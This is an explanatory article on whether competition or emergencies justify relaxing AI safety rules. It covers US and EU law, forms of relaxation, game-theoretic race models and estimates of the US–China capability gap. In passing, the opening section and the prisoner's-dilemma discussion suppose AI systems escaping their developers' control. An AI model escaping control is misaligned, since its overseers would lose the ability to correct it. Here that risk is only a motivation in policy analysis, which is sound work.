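# Emergency and competition as grounds for relaxing AI safety requirements

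## AI safety requirements and the ways they are relaxed

An AI safety requirement is a rule, binding or voluntary, that a developer or user of an AI system must meet before or while building, releasing or using it. A legislature can impose one by statute, a government can impose one on its own departments, and a company can promise to follow one. The most disputed rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These rules stem from a worry that such models could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks without human supervision, or escape their developers' control.

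Relaxing a safety requirement means suspending, weakening, delaying or removing it. Governments and companies do this for many reasons, two of which have become prominent in AI policy. One is the race claim, that a requirement must be relaxed because a rival company or country would otherwise gain an important advantage. The other is the emergency claim, that a grave and imminent threat leaves no time to follow the ordinary rules.

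### The main kinds of requirement

Capability testing is meant to find out what dangerous things a model can do, ideally before the public can use it. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Providers must also document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

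AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an archive copy of a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), directs US federal agencies to test any "high-impact" AI before they deploy it. AI is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code must test from outside, for instance by querying the service and observing the answers. The memo does not bind companies, but it can affect them through procurement, since it encourages agencies to consider contract terms that prioritize monitoring and evaluating the AI they buy.

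Safeguards against misuse stop users from getting harmful help from a model. A developer can filter the model's outputs, detect abusive use or train the model to refuse harmful requests. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, makes some safeguards a legal requirement. A provider may not market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards.

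A third kind of requirement protects model weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine a model's outputs. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's external checks. A 2025 California statute, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, but does not prescribe particular protections (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It applies this requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), a second-hand account of an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

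SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so from 2027 outsiders will see only a yearly anonymised summary. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no federal law or regulation in the United States requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government.

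Audits let an outsider check whether a company does what it claims. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require them of frontier developers, starting in January 2028, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, which must hire an independent third party to audit them every year, according to another law firm briefing, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

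The United States still has no single comprehensive federal AI law, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes, so AI safety there depends largely on company promises. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on safety protocols and internal monitoring. The accord is voluntary and 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Delo reports that it does not require companies to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadline.

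A frontier safety framework is a more detailed kind of promise: a developer's published policy on which safeguards it applies at which level of dangerous capability. These frameworks began as voluntary documents, but SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties, a role that Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law* also describes. But the law still leaves most of a framework's content to the company, including the choice of thresholds and safeguards.

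### Forms of relaxation

Repeal removes a requirement for everyone. The body that made a rule can normally repeal it, so a legislature can repeal its own statute and a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order. On the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked a Biden-era order on AI risks. According to the Los Angeles Times, his administration also cancelled the requirement that developers share safety test results with the federal government. Formal repeal is easy to see because the repealing act is a published document.

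A delay keeps a requirement but postpones the date it takes effect. If a statute sets that date, only the legislature can change it, and it must do so in public. The EU's July 2026 amendments postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A late start date is a relaxation only if the requirement was originally due to take effect earlier. Illinois's original act set the 2028 date for its audits, so the state would be relaxing the requirement only if it moved that date back, for example to 2030.

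In a federal country, national law can also override state law, which American lawyers call preemption. Congress can do this by statute, after a recorded vote, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It is disputed whether the executive branch can override state law without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No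 President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Federal override of state law relaxes a requirement only if the federal rule is weaker than the state rule it displaces, or if there is no federal rule. Whether the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would relax requirements depends on its wording. Its first version would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that one of the bill's two sponsors is rewriting it to override only less stringent state laws.

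An exemption places a whole class of systems, users or situations outside a requirement. Whoever writes the rule grants it, usually in the rule's text. The OMB memo does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, and it exempts intelligence agencies from its minimum safety practices. It also exempts pilot programmes of limited scale and duration if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them. The exemptions are published, but it is harder to find out who uses them. Agencies must track pilot certifications centrally, for example, but those records are not necessarily public.

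A waiver exempts a named party from a requirement that stays in force for others. Under the same memo, an agency's Chief AI Officer may waive a safety practice for a specific AI application, and may not delegate the decision. The officer must first find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency reports the waiver and its supporting evidence to OMB within 30 days, recertifies it every year and, as far as law and government policy allow, publishes a summary with the justification. An agency with no active waivers or determinations must say so publicly. Being behind a competitor is not a ground for a waiver, so an official who wanted to waive a test because another country was ahead would have to show that the test was obstructing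 the agency's critical work.

Derogation is a temporary departure from a rule that the rule's own text allows in exceptional circumstances. For example, a testing statute might let the health minister suspend it for thirty days during an epidemic. The legislature has then decided in advance what counts as exceptional, who may act and for how long. A waiver need not have such limits, and the memo's waivers can run for years if the officer keeps recertifying them. If the minister must justify the suspension again to extend it past thirty days, the clause has a sunset, a date on which a relaxation ends unless someone justifies it again. The public may or may not learn of a derogation, depending on whether the clause requires a notice.

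Non-enforcement leaves the text of a requirement unchanged, but the authority that could act on a violation does not. According to Latham & Watkins, only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's new act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A single office therefore decides how much the audit duty matters in practice. Non-enforcement is the hardest form of relaxation to observe because a decision not to open a case rarely produces a public document, and outsiders find it hard to distinguish from full compliance or a shortage of staff.

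Companies can also rewrite their own policies, and they need nobody's permission to change a purely voluntary promise. In 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* quotes the new commitment, which holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of another on a stated measure of capability. A provision that makes safeguards depend on what rivals do is a competitor clause. SB 53 now requires a large frontier developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute sets no standard for the justification, and companies can still drop a practice they never published without telling the public.

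### Urgency, rivalry and emergency

Arguments for relaxing an AI safety requirement often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that time is short (urgency), that someone else will gain (rivalry), and that a threat is grave, imminent and exceptional (emergency).

Suppose a company, Halden, has promised in its framework to spend two weeks testing every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons. A model is ready on 1 March, and Halden releases it that day without testing it.

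Halden might plead urgency because a contract with a large customer lapses on 10 March unless the model is available. The evidence would be the contract, the customer's refusal to extend it and the money at stake. Halden would also have to explain why it could not begin testing an earlier version in February, since a company can create its own deadlines. If all of this checks out, Halden has shown that the test is expensive, but not that any rival would benefit or that anyone is in danger.

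Halden might instead cite competition, because a competitor plans to release a comparable model on 8 March. The relevant evidence would then be how capable the competitor's model is, how firm the release date is, and what Halden or the public would lose if Halden released its own model a week later. Halden may add that the competitor's model will give would-be weapon makers the same help anyway. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk one developer adds given the risk that other developers' systems already pose. To support it, Halden would need to know how dangerous its own model is, which the test it skipped would have measured.

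In the emergency version, criminals are shutting down hospital networks through a software flaw, and Halden's model can find and repair the flaw faster than any existing tool. There may be no competitor. Halden needs evidence that the attacks are real, that patients will come to harm within days and that the model works as described. It must also show necessity, meaning that no less harmful measure would achieve the same end. That is difficult here, since Halden could give the model to the hospitals' security teams alone and test it for two weeks before releasing it to anyone else. Even a real emergency would then justify only a restricted release.

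The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is missing. If nobody can document the competitor's plans, the promise to test stands if Halden bears the burden, but the release stands if Halden's critics bear it. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before anyone accepts the claim, so a rumour about 8 March might meet a low standard but not a high one.

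The three claims can all be true at once, and a rival's gain might itself be the threat, for example when the rival is a hostile state. Whether a race can therefore be an emergency is a question of both law and fact.

### Badly designed and obsolete rules

Some relaxations are justified on the grounds that a rule is badly designed or out of date, an argument that doesn't depend on competition or an emergency. The EU's July 2026 amendments rest largely on this argument. According to their preamble, technical standards arrived late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. An unclear definition of "safety component" also risked pulling harmless systems into the high-risk class, and a strict duty to train staff in AI did not suit every firm. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That definition is expected to become outdated,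 so from 2027 a state department must review each year whether it still covers frontier models.

The evidence for such a change concerns what the rule costs, which risks it catches and whether anyone can comply with it. The change still deserves scrutiny. The EU legislators describe their aim as simplification without any loss of protection. That is plausible for a clearer definition but less so for a postponement, because people go without the protection until the new date. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a stronger example from a December 2026 panel, where Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. If he describes those laws correctly, they need fixing regardless of competition.

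## The argument for relaxing safety rules in a race, premise by premise

Senior politicians and AI companies support the race claim. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the Biden-era order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. The law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) quotes all three in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* to argue against them.

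None of these statements is a complete argument, which is normal for a press release or a post on social media. To justify relaxing a particular safety requirement, an argument would need five premises:

1. A rival is close.
2. Coming second would do grave harm.
3. The requirement costs enough time to change who leads.
4. The harm avoided by staying ahead exceeds the risk added by relaxing the requirement.
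5. No safer measure would protect the lead.

The conclusion fails if any one of these premises is false. In the Halden example, a two-week weapons test makes no difference to the race if the nearest rival is two years behind. If coming second would only cost Halden some sales, the public has no reason to accept more danger. The test might also run alongside other launch work and cause no delay. Even if Halden does lose the lead by running the test, the test may do more good than keeping the lead would. And if extra staff could finish the test in three days, Halden has no need to drop it.

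In public statements, politicians and companies usually name the rival and describe the harm of losing to it. They often assert that rules slow developers down, but rarely say by how much. Sacks, for example, gave no estimate of the delay that Biden's order caused, or of the risk it reduced. They most often omit a comparison between the benefit of relaxing the rules and the added risk, and a search for a safer measure. OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are partial exceptions. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in place of state laws. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that AI itself posed grave threats to national security, while also arguing that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries.

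### A stronger version

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct a fuller version of the argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) before criticising it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Supporters of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that a rival is building it or probably will, and that it will give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. A country's security would then depend on who builds AGI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a widely read 2024 forecast that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

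Supporters can also argue that a short delay might matter because, if AI systems take over much of AI research, each advance could speed up the next, and a head start of a few weeks could grow into a large lead. On added risk, they can argue that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend, may need the most capable models, both to study and to use as assistants. If so, slowing development would slow alignment research too, and the extra time would improve safety less than it appears to. An earlier AGI would also bring its benefits sooner, such as cures for diseases.

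The racing view also recommends slowing rivals down, which complicates the argument for relaxing safety rules. A government that could hold back a rival, for instance by restricting exports of advanced chips, might keep its lead without giving up any safety requirement.

### The break-even condition

Premise 4 compares two harms, neither of which is certain, so each must be multiplied by the change in its probability. Relaxing a requirement pays only if

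(fall in the chance that the rival wins) × (harm if it wins) > (rise in the chance of catastrophe) × (harm of catastrophe).

Suppose, for illustration, that relaxing a testing rule would lower the rival's chance of winning from 20% to 18% and raise the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 3%. Both changes are two percentage points, so the country gains only if the rival's victory would be worse than the catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe rose by only 0.2 points, the country would gain if the rival's victory were more than a tenth as bad as the catastrophe.

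If the rival responds by relaxing its own rules, its chance returns to 20%. The gain is gone, but the chance of catastrophe is still 3%. The table below adds the case in which only the rival relaxes and its chance rises to 22%. It sets the harm of catastrophe at 100 units and leaves out any extra catastrophe risk from the rival's relaxation. Including that risk would make both rows in which the rival relaxes worse.

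| Who relaxes | Rival wins | Catastrophe | Expected harm if the rival's victory is as bad as catastrophe | Expected harm if it is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 1% | 21 | 41 |
| Only the country | 18% | 3% | 21 | 39 |
| Both | 20% | 3% | 23 | 43 |
| Only the rival | 22% | 1% | 23 | 45 |

In the last column, the country does better by relaxing its rules whether the rival keeps its own (39 is less than 41) or relaxes them (43 is less than 45). If the rival faces the same choice, both will relax and end up at 43, although both could have had 41. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the one that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to illustrate the racing view, each side scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0.

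The dilemma depends on how the sides rank the outcomes. If racing alone were worth only 2.5, because a hurried AGI might escape its developer's control, each side would do better to hold back as long as the other did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing endangers the likely winner too. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because each side can influence what the other does.

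The condition also depends heavily on how bad the rival's victory would be. Someone who thinks it would be ten times as bad as the catastrophe should accept up to 20 extra percentage points of catastrophe risk to cut the rival's chance of winning by two points. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might reason this way and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A ratio of ten is hard to defend if the catastrophe is human extinction, but easier if it is, say, a severe cyberattack.

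### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled how far competition could reduce safety. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds. When µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

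A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, so it has no reason to take risks. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is the assumption behind the first of the two harm columns above. The model's solution is its Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

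Suppose first that every team knows how capable all the others are, and that the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth just under s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up gains nothing by undercutting as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity lets it double its safety to 0.6.

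In the second case, no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But each of the n teams already wins with probability 1/n, so the added risk from the cut lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. In the third case, each team knows its own capability but not the others', and only the less capable teams take risks.

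The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for some sample values:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | No knowledge | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. Surprisingly, the teams in this model are safest when they know nothing. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners, whereas an ignorant team cannot tell whether it is in a close race. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, as in the bottom row, it is safer for every team to know everything than for each to know only about itself. The authors also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and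 reach agreements.

In all three cases, the race reduces safety without changing the teams' chances of winning, much as in the row of the earlier table where both countries relax. If teams know their own capabilities, the most capable team wins, as it would if everyone took full precautions. Teams that know nothing each win with probability 1/n either way.

The model assumes much of what supporters of relaxation have to prove, including that there is one race with one winner, that the prize is enormous, and that any increase in safety reduces speed. Because these are assumptions, the model cannot be used to show that a particular test would make a developer lose its lead. It also assumes that capabilities are fixed, that all teams feel the same enmity, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Finally, it assumes that teams know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, which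 real developers do not know.

### What later models changed

*To regulate or not* (2019) keeps the trade-off between safety and speed but divides the race into many steps. Safe developers give up some of their payoff and advance at a speed of 1, while unsafe ones give up nothing and move faster. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do well become more common over time.

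*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing. It models two countries that might build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and assumes, based on expert surveys, that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the countries are nearly level and do not fear catastrophe enough, both race. If they fear it enough, both pause out of self-interest. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other to keep to it, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, warned of something like that last outcome when it argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

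Roussel and colleagues say that these in-between cases appear partly because their model lets catastrophe be worse than losing. But catastrophe was already worse than losing in the 2013 model at any enmity below 1, so the all-or-nothing choice may be a more important reason. Their more useful point for the race claim is that the best policy depends on how close the rival is, how much the winner gains and how bad a catastrophe would be. A smaller gain for the winner and moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence both make a joint pause easier to sustain.

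Other recent models let firms respond to each other as the race goes on. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), research by any firm adds to a shared risk of disaster, and firms see a rival's internal progress only after a delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. This seems to contradict the 2013 result, in which ignorance was safest. Whether knowing a rival's progress is dangerous probably depends on whether firms can still respond to it. A firm can reward a rival's restraint, or answer a breach, only if it can see what the rival is doing. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can't respond to what it learns afterwards.

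### "If we do not, someone else will"

A developer may also defend a dangerous step by saying that another developer would take it anyway. This argument differs from the race claim because it can apply even when nobody gains from being first. If it is right, relaxing a requirement adds almost no risk, so even a small benefit could justify it. The competitor clause that Anthropic adopted in 2026 seems to rest on a related idea.

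The classic discussion is a 1975 essay by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", also published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003). In one example, a scientist takes a job improving chemical weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says that someone else would do the work if he refused. Glover thinks this is hard to answer for anyone who, like him, judges actions by their consequences.

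Glover first separates it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal a bowl of beans from one of a hundred villagers. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl and claims to have harmed nobody, since no villager would notice a missing bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm, which he calls the principle of divisibility. Some AI risks have this form, as when thieves can steal model weights from any of ten careless developers. Each developer has added to the danger, however small its share.

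He thinks some familiar replies fail when an act really makes no difference. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help, because a fair description of the act has to include that someone else would do it if this person didn't. He also denies that it is unfair to leave the effort to others in such cases, because not voting in an election that is already decided burdens nobody, unlike ceasing to help push a car, which makes the others push harder. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay, objects that someone can think unfairness wrong even when it burdens nobody. The fairness objection is stronger in an AI race anyway, because a developer that drops its tests puts pressure on the rivals that keep theirs, which makes it more like the person who stops pushing the car.

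A better reply is that refusing has side effects. The scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, may influence his colleagues and can campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls spirals. For example, when people lose confidence in a currency they sell it, and the falling price reduces confidence further. Relaxing a safety requirement could start a spiral if each developer cites the previous one's decision to justify its own. Glover admits that an obscure scientist may have little influence, whereas someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a great deal. The few frontier developers are closer to Russell's position, so they are the least able to claim that their example makes no difference.

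Another reply is to refuse to take part whatever the result. Glover names it after the Russian writer Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might rule the world, but not with his help. Glover objects that other people may suffer as a result of the refusal. He discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. If the visitor refuses in order to protect his integrity, nineteen people die whom he could have saved. A supporter of relaxing safety rules could raise the same objection to a careful developer that stays out of the race while a careless one takes the lead. But unlike Williams's visitor, a developer does not know what will happen if it refuses.

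Glover says we should accept the argument if the side effects do not outweigh it. We would still need to know whether someone else would build an equally dangerous system, and how soon. If that system would arrive six months later, the first developer has removed six months in which others could have prepared for it.

### Abiri's objection and the best answer to it

Abiri attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve in the near term. He rejects the three assumptions he says this belief depends on: that a lead gained through deregulation will last, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

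He argues that AI leads don't last, because knowledge spreads through published research, open models, leaks and researchers who change jobs. By one measure, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in about a year. In response to the concern that rules cause delay, he says good rules can even speed things up. The median US review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This shows that an efficient regulator can be much faster than a slow one, but it doesn't show that review takes no time. He also concedes that bad rules can be expensive, and cites the US banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

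His main argument is that deregulation threatens security. Without rules, he says, AI will make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then put biological weapons within reach of more groups, and may eventually lead to systems that nobody controls. If every country relaxes its rules to get ahead, all of them face these dangers and none keeps its lead, hence the term "mutually assured deregulation". As evidence that deregulation extends beyond the United States, he notes that China dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023. But Beijing kept mandatory security assessments, and he acknowledges that outsiders have to infer its motives. The episode is therefore weak evidence that China would relax its rules if the United States did. The mandatory assessments also undercut Sacks's suggestion that China leaves its developers alone.

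The best answer builds on Abiri's own concession that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive strategic benefits. A supporter can argue that even a shorter lead would be decisive if AI soon speeds up AI research, because the leader could pull away before anyone caught up. Rapid catch-up also helps the supporter's case in one respect, because a short delay is more likely to change who comes first when the rival is close.

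The supporter can also ask for much less than the wholesale deregulation that Abiri attacks. A government might suspend one slow test for one class of AI system and keep every rule that protects model weights, since anyone who stole the weights would gain the lead. A careful leader could then use part of its lead to work on safety. The 2013 model gives this some support, because a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions without losing its lead. But in that model the lead comes from skill. A developer that got ahead by skipping precautions would have to go back and take them, and by then it might be under just as much pressure as before.

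A further weakness of the answer is that if a lead of a few weeks could decide who dominates the world, the rival also has strong reason to relax its rules. The gain from relaxing them is therefore least likely to last when the stakes are highest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country that expected to lose such a race might start a war to stop it.

Not all supporters of American leadership accept that safety has to give way. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers argue that staying ahead requires managing risk. They compare AI to nuclear power, whose development stalled for decades after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that a serious accident could also make the leader lose its lead, a possibility the break-even condition leaves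 out.

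## Whether there is a race, how close it is and what being second costs

The race argument for relaxing AI safety requirements assumes that a rival is close and that coming second would do grave harm. Whether either is true depends on what the race is for. American politicians who speak of an AI race with China may mean a contest for customers, for military power, or for the first AI system that can do AI research largely by itself. A country can lead in one of these contests while trailing in another.

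The contest for customers has no finish line, and the evidence about it is sales and use. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in The Washington Post, sees the prize as supplying "the digital lifeblood of the global economy". China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, an 80,000 Hours podcast transcript. But many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They have overtaken American models in total downloads on sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, according to Chan's (2026) testimony to a congressional committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

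The military contest depends on which systems armed forces deploy and how well those systems work. Most of that is secret, and the usual public benchmarks do not measure it.

Automated AI research is closer to having a finish line, because a developer whose system could build its own successors might pull away from everyone else. The best evidence of where developers stand would be what their unreleased systems can do and how much computing power they have. A test before public release may not set a developer back much in this race. If Halden, the invented company from the earlier example, delays a launch by two weeks, it loses two weeks of sales, but its researchers can keep using the model unless the rule also covers internal use.

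### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the gap ask how long ago the leader's models were as good as the rival's best model is now. To combine many tests into one score, evaluators often borrow item response theory, a method from school examinations. In its simplest version, a model with capability θ attempts a task of difficulty δ and succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

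A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) solves the task half the time. The evaluator finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, then looks for the older American model whose capability matches the new Chinese model's. The gap is the time between their release dates.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. On CAISI's scale, where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, the model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The closest American match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

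DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. They differ from CAISI's largely because of the choice of tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some non-public ones that developers could not easily have trained on. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, similarly found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warned that some private testers run Chinese models through outside hosts, which may degrade the models and make the gap look larger. CAISI avoided that problem by running the model on cloud servers it controlled and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. However, CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, which is a reason to compare its figures with others.

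Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Open-weight models* lists successive estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. This is not quite the gap between China and the United States, since the Chinese company Alibaba also sells access to closed models and the American company OpenAI has released open ones. Epoch also compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, and that every model at the frontier in that period was American.

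*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compared models' cyberattack skills on 70 short tasks and on simulated computer networks. It covered DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested GLM-5.2 in cyber and other fields. The table lists the results by date of publication. For CAISI's July report, the gaps are the differences between release dates.

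| Published | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open against best closed models, general capability | 4 months on average since January |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
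| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so on its tests open models had gained ground by mid-2026. Epoch's general estimate of the gap rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag might reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

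### Why some measures show almost no gap

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, the work of building the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared America's commanding lead gone. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi well behind the leading American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the American models. In a second test, on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the American models gained the most serious kind of control in about 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi did so in none.

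The estimated gap between Kimi and the US frontier depends heavily on the index used. The newsletter post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put Kimi five to seven weeks behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives heavy weight to short coding problems and agentic tasks, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary estimate of Epoch's index. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks contained no cyber tests and little serious mathematics.

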